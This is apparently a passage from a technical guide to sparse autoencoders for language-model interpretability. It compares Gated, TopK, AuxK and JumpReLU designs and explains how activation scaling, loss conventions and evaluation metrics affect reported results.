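Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compute two pre-activations for every latent:

z_gate = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

z_mag = W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag

A latent fires only if z_gate is positive, and its activation is then ReLU(z_mag). Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, so both paths use the same direction and differ only in scale and bias. This adds only two parameters per latent.

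The gate's yes-or-no output is flat almost everywhere and passes no gradient back, so the loss trains the gate through its pre-activation:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(z_gate) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction, which the decoder makes from ReLU(z_gate) instead of the real activations. Without this auxiliary term, the penalty would close every gate.

In the three-latent example, training an ordinary SAE with λ = 1 gives the third latent an activation of 1.5, although 2 would reconstruct the input exactly. In a Gated SAE, the penalty and the auxiliary term together bring z_gate to the same value of 1.5. But z_mag appears only in the first term, so it can rise to 2, and the SAE outputs exactly (1.2, 1.6). The shrinkage now affects only z_gate, which determines whether the latent fires.

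The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate but not the decoder vectors, which would otherwise adapt to the shrunken values. In tests on gelu-1l, unfreezing the decoder worsened the trade-off between L0 and loss recovered. Giving the two paths fully separate encoder matrices also made it slightly worse, as did removing the learned scale.

The second decoder pass adds about 50% to the compute for each training update, so the team compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that were 50% wider. The Gated SAEs still recovered more loss at any L0 on all the sites tested in gelu-1l, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed half as many active latents to recover the same loss.

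Better reconstruction did not clearly make the latents easier to interpret. Raters scored 342 latents from the two larger models 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.26 that is labelled 90% in the text but 95% in a figure caption. All the raters were authors or their colleagues. The team concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable.

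### Replacing resampling in the Gated recipe

The original Gated recipe kept unit-length decoder vectors and resampling from Anthropic's 2023 method. One of the Gated authors said in an online comment that Anthropic's April penalty could replace both. This made the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction marginally worse, which might be acceptable in exchange for a simpler training loop.

The swap works only if the April penalty and the auxiliary term both send gradients to the decoder or both treat it as frozen. In the three-latent example, the penalty's gradient on the decoder vector cancels the one from the reconstruction error, which in a Gated SAE comes from the auxiliary term. If only the auxiliary term uses a frozen decoder, as in the original recipe, nothing cancels the penalty's gradient, and it keeps shortening a vector that was already right. The author reported that both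 consistent versions performed about equally well and clearly better than the mixed one.

According to the same comment, the comparison was fair only if both versions initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised λ gradually. Someone who adopted the whole April recipe could see an improvement and wrongly credit the new penalty. In the JumpReLU paper's later comparison, described in the previous chapter, the two Gated versions performed similarly.

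### TopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took an activation function from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. It keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

The loss is only the squared reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖². L0 equals k by construction, so the trainer sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

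If the example SAE has no encoder biases, its pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. With k = 1, only the third latent fires, at 2. The reconstruction is exact, and the loss does not reward a smaller activation.

A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents, k, for every token, however simple or complicated the token is, which the team considers likely to be suboptimal. The autoencoder also adapts to the k used in training. Allowing slightly more latents afterwards still improved the reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. Adding a second loss term that uses 4k latents, at one eighth of the weight, fixed this but slightly worsened results at the original k.

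A latent in a TopK SAE can die even if its pre-activation is positive. If k other latents always have larger pre-activations, it never fires and gets no gradient. The team therefore added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

### From ghost gradients to AuxK

AuxK uses the error that the live latents leave behind, e = x − x̂. From the latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, it picks the k_aux with the largest pre-activations on the current token, typically 512. Their combined output through the ordinary decoder is ê, and the full loss is

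L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as similar to ghost gradients. Both methods ask dead latents to model the remaining error, but AuxK drops most of the machinery that caused trouble in early 2024.

| | Ghost gradients, January 2024 | AuxK, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents used | All dead latents | The top k_aux dead latents |
| Activation | Exponential of the pre-activation | The pre-activation itself |
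| Size of the output | Scaled to half the length of the error | Not rescaled |
| Weight of the extra term | Matched to the ordinary error | Small fixed coefficient |
| Extra compute | About 100%, by Anthropic's estimate | About 10% |

Suppose the error is (0.3, 0.4), as in the ghost-gradient example, and two dead latents with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have pre-activations 0.1 and 0.2. Then ê = (0.1, 0.2) and ‖e − ê‖² is 0.08. A gradient step raises both pre-activations, because each is smaller than the matching component of the error. If the pre-activations were 0.5 and 0.6, the step would lower them. Ghost gradients could not correct the size of the dead latents' output, because they rescaled it before comparing it with the error.

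Dropping the rescaling also removes a flaw that Google DeepMind had found, where each dead latent received too large a gradient when few were dead. In AuxK, a latent's gradient depends on how well the selected group fits the error, and there is no fixed total to divide among the latents.

AuxK adds little computation because it reuses the encoder's pre-activations, which account for most of the computation. The team found that changing α or k_aux had fairly little effect on training. Adam may partly explain why this is true of α. A dead latent's weights receive gradients only from AuxK, and Adam compensates for the overall size of gradients, so halving α barely changes the updates to those weights. This holds only if epsilon, a small constant that Adam adds to the divisor when scaling updates, is much smaller than the gradients. The team found that epsilon had to be small enough and often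 used 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.

In an appendix, the team adds that it normalizes the AuxK error separately for every token, because the size of the error changes during training, but it doesn't write out the calculation. It also doesn't specify whether e is a fixed target. If it isn't, AuxK also changes the live latents, by training them to leave errors that dead latents can fit. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that no gradient flows through the error in its version.

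### OpenAI's ablation tests

Gao and colleagues ran controlled tests, which Anthropic's recipes had lacked. The tests below all used GPT-2 small with k = 32. The first used SAEs with 2 million latents, and the others used 128,000.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| AuxK and an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder | Together account for most of the reduction in dead latents |
| Encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder | Substantially lower reconstruction error |
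| Initial encoder scaled so that the first output is as long as the input | No effect with the transposed start, slightly worse without it |
| Encoder bias | No effect on the final error, slightly faster convergence |
| Decoder vectors held at length one | Slightly lower error |

The earlier figure of up to 90% dead latents is for SAEs with neither AuxK nor the transposed start. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early in training and then generally fell. The paper plots the share of dead latents for each combination, but its text gives no percentages for AuxK alone or the transposed start alone. It reports only that AuxK removed almost all dead latents by the end of training.

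The largest SAE, trained on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, used both the transposed start and the auxiliary loss (AuxK) and had 7% dead latents. Anthropic's 4-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, which used the transposed start but no auxiliary loss, had about 35% dead latents by the same 10-million-token definition. This is consistent with AuxK reducing dead latents, but the two SAEs also differed in their language model, activation function and training run.

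The team had weaker evidence for some of its other choices. Averaging the SAE's weights over recent steps made it slightly less sensitive to the learning rate. The team kept the learning rate constant because decay did not consistently shorten training, although they noticed informally that decay reduced the number of dead latents. The GPT-4 runs needed gradient clipping to stay stable at higher learning rates, but the GPT-2 runs didn't use it.

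Later results suggest that AuxK helps but doesn't always solve the problem. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that AuxK slightly improved reconstruction at a given L0. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared the number of dead latents during training with and without the loss, and found that the loss clearly kept it from rising. That paper calls the method "Ghost Grad", but its formula and α of 1/32 are those of AuxK, so a reader could easily mistake the result for support for Anthropic's original method.

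*SynthSAEBench* (2026) used synthetic data to test two descendants of TopK: BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents. At an L0 of 15, both had more dead latents despite the auxiliary loss, especially the Matryoshka SAEs. These latents still fired occasionally, but less than once in the window used to classify latents as dead. Adapting the auxiliary loss to the nested design reduced the number of dead latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also adapts AuxK to its architecture, by selecting dead latents across all layers at once.

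### JumpReLU SAEs

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a design with a single encoder path and no auxiliary loss. Each latent has a learned threshold θ. A pre-activation z passes through unchanged if it is above θ and becomes zero otherwise. The loss counts active latents directly:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

A ReLU SAE can remove weak false activations only by lowering the encoder bias, which also weakens every genuine activation. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its feature is present and sometimes 0.4 when it isn't. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false activations but reduces the genuine one to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5, below which the latent outputs zero, also removes them but keeps the genuine activation at 2.

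The difficulty is training the threshold. On a single token, moving θ slightly almost never changes whether the latent fires, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over all the data, however, the loss does change smoothly, because a small move in θ switches the latent on or off for a few tokens near the threshold. The gradient of this average loss is

(G − λ) × p(θ)

Here G is the average rise in squared error from switching the latent off on tokens where its pre-activation equals θ, and p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at that value. The threshold should fall if G is larger than λ, because keeping the latent on for those tokens then reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds, and should rise if G is smaller.

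Almost no token lands exactly on θ, so the method uses those in a narrow window around it. The width of that window is the bandwidth ε. Take θ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, and suppose 20 of the 4,096 activations in a batch have pre-activations between 0.45 and 0.55. If switching the latent off would raise their squared error by 0.3 on average, the estimated gradient is

20 × (0.3 − 0.2) / (4,096 × 0.1) ≈ 0.005

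The gradient is positive, so the optimizer lowers the threshold.

The code implements this with a straight-through estimator, which leaves a function's output unchanged but substitutes an artificial derivative when computing gradients. This derivative is zero outside the window and proportional to 1/ε inside it. The team showed that averaging these artificial gradients over a batch gives exactly the window estimate above. The count penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder learn from reconstruction error alone.

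Choosing ε is therefore a trade-off, because a narrow window contains few tokens and gives a noisy estimate, while a wide one biases the estimate by including tokens whose pre-activations are too far from θ to be informative. The team tried several values and settled on 0.001 for both ε and the initial θ, with inputs scaled to a mean squared length of one. The team reports that these settings worked from one-layer models up to Gemma 2 9B. It plots no results for other bandwidths, but does show that the shape of the window hardly matters.

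The chosen window, 0.001 wide, is wide enough to be useful at the start of training. For activations with about 4,000 entries, a random encoder direction of length one gives pre-activations with a typical size of about 0.016. If these follow a bell curve, the window contains about 2.5% of them, or roughly 100 in a batch of 4,096.

Two further details are easy to miss in a reimplementation. The code trains the logarithm of θ, which keeps the threshold positive. It also applies a ReLU before the threshold, because θ can fall below half the bandwidth, and negative pre-activations would then enter the window and distort the gradient. The ReLU doesn't change the SAE's output, so checking the output wouldn't show that it was missing. The paper includes pseudocode for both steps, and two outside readers found errors in an earlier version, according to the acknowledgements. Anthropic later published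 its own JumpReLU recipe.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Five raters scored 405 latents for interpretability, and the three designs received similar scores. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents than Gated SAEs that fired on over 10% of tokens, though these made up less than 0.06% of all latents.

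### Anthropic's replication

In June 2024, before the JumpReLU paper appeared, an Anthropic update compared Gated and TopK SAEs with Anthropic's standard SAEs. Both new designs substantially reduced reconstruction error at a given L0, and they performed about equally well. The update shows the size of the gain only in a graph.

Anthropic initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder in both the Gated and TopK SAEs. It let decoder vectors vary in length in the Gated SAE but not in the TopK SAE. It had spent less effort optimizing these two designs than its standard SAE, and had not implemented AuxK. Both facts should have favoured the standard SAE.

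The designs also differed in how often their latents fired:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic reported that both new designs have a larger number of dense latents than the standard one, but for the Gated SAE this is true at the 0.1% cut-off and not at 1%. In a TopK run with k = 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Anthropic took this as a reason to choose smaller values of k, which the lower reconstruction error makes practical.

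The team was wary of relying on reconstruction because of an experiment in February, when it replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which flattens out for strong activations. Reconstruction at a given L0 improved, but the latents became much harder to interpret. So in June the team scored 100 latents by hand, without knowing which SAE each came from. It rated each latent on two five-point scales, one for how consistently its examples fitted a pattern and one for how complex the pattern was. It found no discernible difference between the designs.

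Besides being small, the blind test leaves out the range of activation where the designs differ most. Raters saw each latent's strongest examples and several ranges below them, but not the weakest ones, because these differ so much between designs that they would have revealed which was which. An automated test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs agreed with the human ratings. A Gated SAE and a TopK SAE with k = 20 scored as well as a standard SAE whose reconstruction was far worse. Anthropic noted that having fewer weak activations might simply make the new latents easier to predict.

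### How much of the gain came from the design

A new design can look better than it is if its inventors tune it more carefully than the baseline. Anthropic's replication is the best evidence against tuning as the explanation for the gains from Gated and TopK SAEs, because there the old design had received more tuning. The replication can't show how much of the gap in the original papers came from tuning, since it used different language models and gives no numbers for the improvement.

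Gao and colleagues also tuned their baseline ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, trying four learning rates, five L1 coefficients and two resampling intervals, and training for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. These baselines had as few dead latents as the TopK SAEs or fewer, so dead latents can't explain the gap. However, the baselines used the older recipe, with resampling and unit-length decoder vectors. On GPT-4, the team switched the baseline to Anthropic's April penalty and λ warmup and got consistent results, but was less confident in those runs.

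The baseline in the Gated SAE comparison was 50% wider than the Gated SAE, but it used the 2023 design. The paper came out in the same month as Anthropic's April recipe, and the reported gap might have been smaller against a baseline with those newer settings.

Two teams tested how much of the new SAEs' improvement came from correcting shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a Gated SAE. OpenAI recalculated the activations of a trained ReLU SAE, which also closed only part of the gap to TopK. Both results suggest that the new training methods also find better directions or choose better which latents should fire. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, however, the same kind of correction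 closed most of the gap.

Some of the gain is available without training a new design. OpenAI found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. Either step removes weak activations without shrinking the strong ones.

With the shared encoder directions that the Gated recipe uses, Gated SAEs can compute the same class of functions as JumpReLU SAEs, so it is also misleading to call the difference between them "architecture". The better reconstruction of JumpReLU SAEs must therefore come from how they are trained, including the loss, the gradient estimate and the settings. Glen Taggart's ProLU, an earlier design that learned a threshold but kept the L1 penalty, did worse than TopK in OpenAI's comparison, which also suggests that a learned threshold isn't enough.

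JumpReLU's small lead over TopK is the result that tuning could most easily have affected. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained all their SAEs with the same learning rate, batch size and Adam settings, and they chose a low beta1 partly because it slightly improved JumpReLU. They don't describe a separate search for TopK's best learning rate. They also didn't include an ordinary ReLU SAE, so their experiments don't measure JumpReLU's gain over the April recipe. They call JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over existing methods, partly because it is more efficient to train. It needs neither an auxiliary loss nor the partial sorting that TopK requires on every token.

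## How activation scaling makes reported scores hard to compare

Researchers compared the SAE designs of 2024 on L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered. These figures also depend on choices unrelated to the design, including the scale of the activations an SAE receives. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raw activation lengths can vary over several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Most teams now rescale the activations, but in different ways, which changes what a published λ or error score means.

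### The conventions

Several projects after 2023 multiplied all activations from a site by one constant. Lieberum and colleagues did this for more than 400 SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did it for 256 SAEs on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. *SAEBench* also used a constant for SAEs trained with the open library dictionary_learning. SAELens, another open library, makes scaling a setting, which its training guide explains (Decode Research, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*).

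| Source | Rescaling | Length afterwards | Undone in the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | None mentioned | Unknown | Not applicable |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | One constant | √n on average | Not stated |
| Gao and colleagues | Each activation centred, then scaled | Exactly 1 | Not possible |
| Lieberum and colleagues | One constant | Mean squared length of 1 | Yes |
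| He and colleagues | One constant | √n on average | Yes |
| *SAEBench* | One constant | Mean squared length of 1 | Yes |
| Decode Research, L1 example | A setting recommended for matching Anthropic | √n on average, if it matches | Not stated |

He et al. scale every activation in the dataset by the same constant, √n divided by the average activation length. But they describe this as normalizing the input to length √n, which can mislead anyone reimplementing these methods into rescaling each activation separately.

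The SAELens guide's full example for an L1 SAE turns activation scaling on and sets λ to 5, Anthropic's default. A shorter example on the same page also sets λ to 5 but leaves out the scaling setting, and the guide refers readers to the configuration classes for the complete list of options. Anyone who copies the shorter example needs to know whether the library scales activations by default, because without scaling, the effect of a λ of 5 depends on how large the activations are.

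Scaling by a single constant is easy to undo after training. If the trainer multiplied the activations by S, dividing both biases by S gives an SAE that takes raw activations as input and reconstructs them, with latent activations S times smaller. Users of the released weights then don't need to preprocess activations, but the λ reported in the paper still applies to the scaled data.

### Converting λ

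Suppose someone multiplies every activation by c. An SAE can produce the same decomposition at the new scale by keeping its weights and multiplying its biases by c, which makes every latent activation c times larger. The squared error grows by c², while the L1 penalty grows only by c. The two terms keep their balance only if λ also grows by c:

‖cx − cx̂‖² + (cλ)‖cf‖₁ = c² (‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁)

In the example from the first chapter, the input (1.2, 1.6) has length 2, and a λ of 1 shrinks the one active latent from 2 to 1.5, a loss of 25%. If the input is multiplied by 10 and λ stays at 1, the latent shrinks from 20 to 19.5, a loss of 2.5%. Raising λ to 10 brings the loss back to 25%.

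JumpReLU SAEs follow a different rule because they penalize the number of active latents, which doesn't change with scale. Multiplying the activations by c requires multiplying λ by c², and the thresholds and bandwidth by c. Rescaling activations from length 1 to length √n therefore multiplies λ by n. For activations with 1,024 entries, a coefficient of 0.001 becomes about 1.

Lieberum and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.001 for inputs of length 1. If decoder vectors have length 1, the equivalent bandwidth for inputs of length √1,024 is 0.032. The SAELens guide has an example with inputs of this length that combines DeepMind's penalty with Anthropic's scaling, but it sets the bandwidth to 0.01, about a third of the converted value. Lieberum and colleagues warn that too small a bandwidth stops the thresholds from training, so the SAE never becomes sparse. Decode Research advises raising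 the bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall, which may partly correct for this difference in units.

The second conversion is needed when one team sums the squared error over the n entries and another averages it, as happened among the 2023 recipes. The team that averages must divide a λ chosen for the summed error by n. Anthropic averaged in 2023 and summed in 2024, although both papers write the error as the same squared norm.

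The April post must sum the squared error over entries, because averaging it would leave no latent active. With 512 entries, averaging would make a λ of 5 act like a summed λ of 2,560, which would zero out any feature weaker than 1,280. The activations have an average length of only √512, or about 22.6.

The default of 5 can therefore be converted into the 2023 convention, given an assumption about the raw activations. For 512 entries and a raw average length r, the averaged coefficient is

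α = (5 / 512) × (r / √512)

The 2023 appendix doesn't give r. If it were 10, α would be about 0.0043. The same penalty looks very different in each combination of units:

| Average length of the data | Error summed | Error averaged |
|---|---|---|
| √512, as in April 2024 | 5 | 0.0098 |
| 10, assumed for raw data | 2.2 | 0.0043 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.00043 |

The largest of these values is more than 11,000 times the smallest, yet both have the same best solution. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing about how strong the penalty was from λ unless they also know the data's scale and how the error was defined.

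These rules preserve the best solution, but training may proceed differently. Adam moves a bias by about the learning rate per step, so a bias that must grow ten times larger needs more steps. Averaging the error and dividing λ by n also makes every gradient n times smaller. Adam largely compensates for this, but the April recipe clips gradients at a length of 1, and the smaller gradients would almost never reach that limit.

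### What normalizing each input discards

Gao and colleagues subtract the average of an activation's entries from every entry and then scale the result to length one. The activation (1, 2, 3) becomes (−0.71, 0, 0.71). So do (2, 4, 6), which is twice as long, and (11, 12, 13), which has a larger average. The SAE receives the same input for all three, so its latents can't represent anything that the language model encodes only in an activation's length or average entry.

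For GPT-2 the loss may be small, because each later block also centres and rescales the residual stream before using it. But length still affects the model, because adding a later block's output changes the direction of a long residual stream less than that of a short one.

Normalizing each input also changes the training objective in a way that no choice of λ can undo. For an L1 SAE and an activation of length r, after centring, the loss in the original units is

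(1 / r²) × (‖x − x̂‖² + λr‖f‖₁)

Each activation thus gets its own coefficient, λr, and its own weight, 1/r². Scaling the whole dataset by one constant makes short activations lose a larger share of their length to shrinkage than long ones, while normalizing each input separately makes that share independent of length. TopK SAEs have no λ, but the weight still applies. Without it, an activation ten times longer than another counts 100 times as much in the loss for the same relative error.

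### A few very large activations

That weighting matters because some activations are far longer than others. Language models often produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few entries on a few tokens, most often the first. For example, passages might have 128 tokens each, with a first activation that always has length 100 and the same direction, and others that have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. An SAE that reproduces the first activation perfectly and returns zeros for the other 127 explains 98.7% of the variance. If every activation had length 1, reproducing only the first would explain less than 1%.

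Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten language models. They split the variance into the part along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and everything else. If the first part makes up a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

error on the rest ≈ reported error / (1 − w)

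where both errors are fractions of the variance they refer to. The approximation held to within 0.2%. In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the rest unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. On GPT-2, SAEs that explained about 99.6% left roughly 14% of the rest unexplained.

These SAEs were small and were trained on only 5 million distinct activations, so longer training might reduce the 33%. The arithmetic applies to any SAE that reconstructs the dominant direction well. The problem is that one number combines this easy direction with thousands of harder ones. The dominant direction may still be important, since massive activations steer attention in the language model.

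The same SAE can score quite differently on raw and normalized activations. Delisle and Tan measured the error of one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs on both. On raw activations, the error as a fraction of variance was 10.9 times as large outside the dominant direction as it was in total. On activations normalized as OpenAI does, it was 1.03 times as large. OpenAI's reported errors therefore don't have this particular problem, but outside evaluations of its SAEs on raw activations will.

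Leaving out the first token works only for some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained 99.7%. Another option is to drop activations longer than a cutoff. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of released SAEs, did this during training but didn't publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs at 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the activations and reduced the ratio between the two errors from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

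Large activations can also distort the scaling constant. If 0.8% of activations are 100 times as long as the rest, scaling the average length to a target leaves ordinary activations at 56% of that target. Scaling the root-mean-square length to the same target leaves them at only 11%, because squaring gives the long activations more influence. In that second case, an L1 coefficient chosen for ordinary activations at full length would be about nine times too strong, and a JumpReLU coefficient about 81 times too strong.

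Lieberum and colleagues exclude start, end and padding tokens, and He and colleagues exclude start and end tokens. This keeps the large activations from distorting the scaling constant if they occur at those tokens. Anthropic doesn't say in its April post whether it excludes any tokens.

The choice of error measure can reverse the ranking of two SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained one SAE on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B after whitening them, which rescales the directions to make their variances more equal. For another SAE, they removed the dominant direction from the input and added it back to the output. Whitening reduced the error outside that direction slightly more, by 39.4% compared with 37.6%. But it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of a standard SAE, while removing the direction lowered the total error.

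### Variance explained has two denominators

Even on the same activations, "variance explained" can mean different things. Gao and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues compare the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the mean, as in the first chapter. He and colleagues print a formula that divides by the activation's squared length, without subtracting the mean. This raises the SAE's score for reconstructing the constant part of the data, which its output bias can learn without any latents.

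Suppose the squared error is 0.25, the variance around the mean is 1 and the mean has a squared length of 3. The first definition gives 75%, and the second gives 1 − 0.25/4, or about 94%. The gap is largest at sites with a large mean, so the second definition can make one site look easier to reconstruct than another. The formula also applies to a single activation, and the paper doesn't specify how the team averaged. If they averaged these percentages over tokens, long activations counted no more than short ones.

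### The baseline for loss recovered

Loss recovered avoids the question of which directions matter by measuring the language model's predictions, but it needs a baseline. Replacing the activations with zeros removes their constant part as well as everything that varies. Replacing them with their mean keeps the constant part. If zeros raise the model's loss by Z and the mean raises it by M, the share of the loss that remains unrecovered converts as follows:

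unrecovered share (mean) = unrecovered share (zeros) × Z / M

By this rule, the 92% in Nanda's replication became about 89%. On his model, an SAE whose latents never fired and whose output bias equalled the mean activation would have represented nothing about the text, but it would still have recovered 25% of the loss on the zero scale.

Where the SAE is applied can affect the score more than the choice between zero and mean ablation. A single MLP or attention block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so removing its output has a limited effect on the loss. An SAE that raises the loss by a given amount therefore scores much lower on a block's output than on the residual stream.

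Bricken and colleagues doubted the zero baseline for a more basic reason. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP, though they don't show the data. A high score may therefore reflect how little of the MLP most predictions need. The April post lists the fraction of loss recovered for MLP and residual-stream SAEs but doesn't define the baseline, so those percentages can't be safely compared with each other or with anyone else's.

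Lieberum et al. and He et al. report the increase in loss directly, which needs no baseline, but the increase still depends on the model and the text. One SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B raised that model's loss by 0.162 on ordinary text and the instruction-tuned version's loss by 0.090 on chat data. He et al. point out that the smaller increase doesn't mean the SAE fits the tuned model better, because predictions on chat data may be less sensitive to errors.

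The two projects also disagree on which site is easiest. Lieberum and colleagues found consistently larger increases in loss for residual-stream SAEs than for those on MLP or attention outputs, which they attribute to the residual stream's role as a bottleneck. He and colleagues report that residual-stream SAEs generally did better on L0, explained variance and the increase in loss. The denominator they used for explained variance might account for that result, but not for the loss result. The language models, SAE designs and exact sites also differed, so neither result is a general rule.

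Gao and colleagues report the lost training compute for GPT-4, which is easier to interpret. But calculating it requires the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which few outside researchers have.

### Why L0 is unstable

L0 doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, provided the biases and thresholds scale with them. But it counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one, which may be why L0 fell by 30% in some of Anthropic's April comparisons while the squared error and the L1 term hardly changed.

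For example, suppose 30 latents have an activation of 1 and another 20 have an activation of 0.01, all with orthogonal decoder vectors of length one. L0 is 50 and the L1 norm is 30.2. If 15 of the weak latents stop firing, L0 falls by 30%, to 35, but the L1 norm falls by only 0.5%. The squared error grows by at most 0.0015, on a model activation whose squared length is about 30.

L0 is also very sensitive to λ. For the residual stream of a four-layer model, Anthropic reports that doubling λ from 5 to 10 cut L0 by almost three quarters, from 33 to 9, while the L1 norm fell by 34%. Two SAEs with the same L0 may therefore differ mainly in how many of their activations are weak. TopK fixes the number of active latents during training, but some of those k latents may still contribute little.

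L0 leaves out any information that bypasses the latents. If an SAE normalizes each input, putting its output back into the language model requires the input's original length and average entry, two numbers that L0 does not count. Delisle and Tan tested how much one such number can matter. Their modified SAE had 64 active latents plus a separate coefficient for the dominant direction. When they allowed it only 63 latents, so that the latents and the coefficient totaled 64, it kept 99.4% of its improvement outside that direction on Qwen-2.5-7B, but only 68% to 80% on three other models.

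The evaluation text also affects L0, the average number of active latents per token. He et al. trained with exactly 50 active latents per token, then replaced TopK with a fixed threshold that gave 50 on average. On documents of about 8,000 tokens, eight times the training length, L0 rose to 55 and reconstruction error rose by 12%.

### What SAEBench standardizes

*SAEBench* removes many of these differences by training more than 200 SAEs under shared conditions and measuring them with the same code. It trains the SAEs on activations from one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. All use the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same scaling method, learning rate, schedules and batch size. For each width and design, *SAEBench* targets L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640.

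The basic measurements use passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The code measures loss recovered on 3,200 passages and sparsity on 32,000, or about 4 million tokens. It excludes start, end and padding tokens from every test, because some released SAEs were never trained on them. It also reports how strongly reconstructions tend to be too short, and how much the model's predicted probabilities change. The team recommends comparing designs across L0 values from 20 to 200, because many of its scores correlate strongly with sparsity.

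The benchmark keeps the zero baseline for loss recovered. SAEs at the same site share that baseline, so the scores can rank them, but the scores are still inflated on the residual stream and can't be compared across models. Excluding special tokens helps when the massive activations occur on a start token, but not when they occur on an ordinary word, as they may if the text has no start token. Delisle and Tan kept the special tokens and found that the dominant direction accounted for 93% of the variance in the middle layer of Pythia-160M and 78% in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

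Using the same training settings for every design puts a design that works best at another learning rate at a disadvantage. SAEs with a sparsity penalty can also miss the L0 targets, which TopK SAEs meet exactly. The team trains every width for the same number of steps, which gives an SAE with 65,000 latents about 16 times the compute of one with 4,000. For SAEs trained by others, such as Lieberum and colleagues, the benchmark standardizes only the measurement, so any differences in data or tuning still affect the scores.

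The sample is also too small to identify dead latents, which are usually defined as those that don't fire for 10 million tokens. Results from the other tests, including those used for the benchmark's rankings of designs, are uncertain too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that several such metrics were noisy or failed to track how well an SAE recovered known features.

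## Why settings fail to transfer across layers, sites and models

Anyone applying a published recipe to another layer or model has to decide which settings to keep. Even within one small model, the same L1 coefficient can produce very different SAEs.

### One coefficient on twelve layers

Bloom trained one SAE on the residual stream at each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, with about 25,000 latents and λ = 0.00008 every time. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists the results:

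| Layer | L0 | L1 | Live latents | Variance explained | Model loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 80.0% | 99.15% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 41.0 | 83.4% | 98.37% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 51.9 | 80.0% | 98.07% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 75.0 | 86.3% | 96.97% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 90.2 | 97.7% | 95.77% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 108.6 | 99.7% | 94.90% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 136.1 | 100% | 93.90% | 3.44 |
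| 7 | 57.3 | 138.1 | 100% | 93.08% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 167.4 | 100% | 92.57% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 198.4 | 100% | 92.05% | 3.45 |
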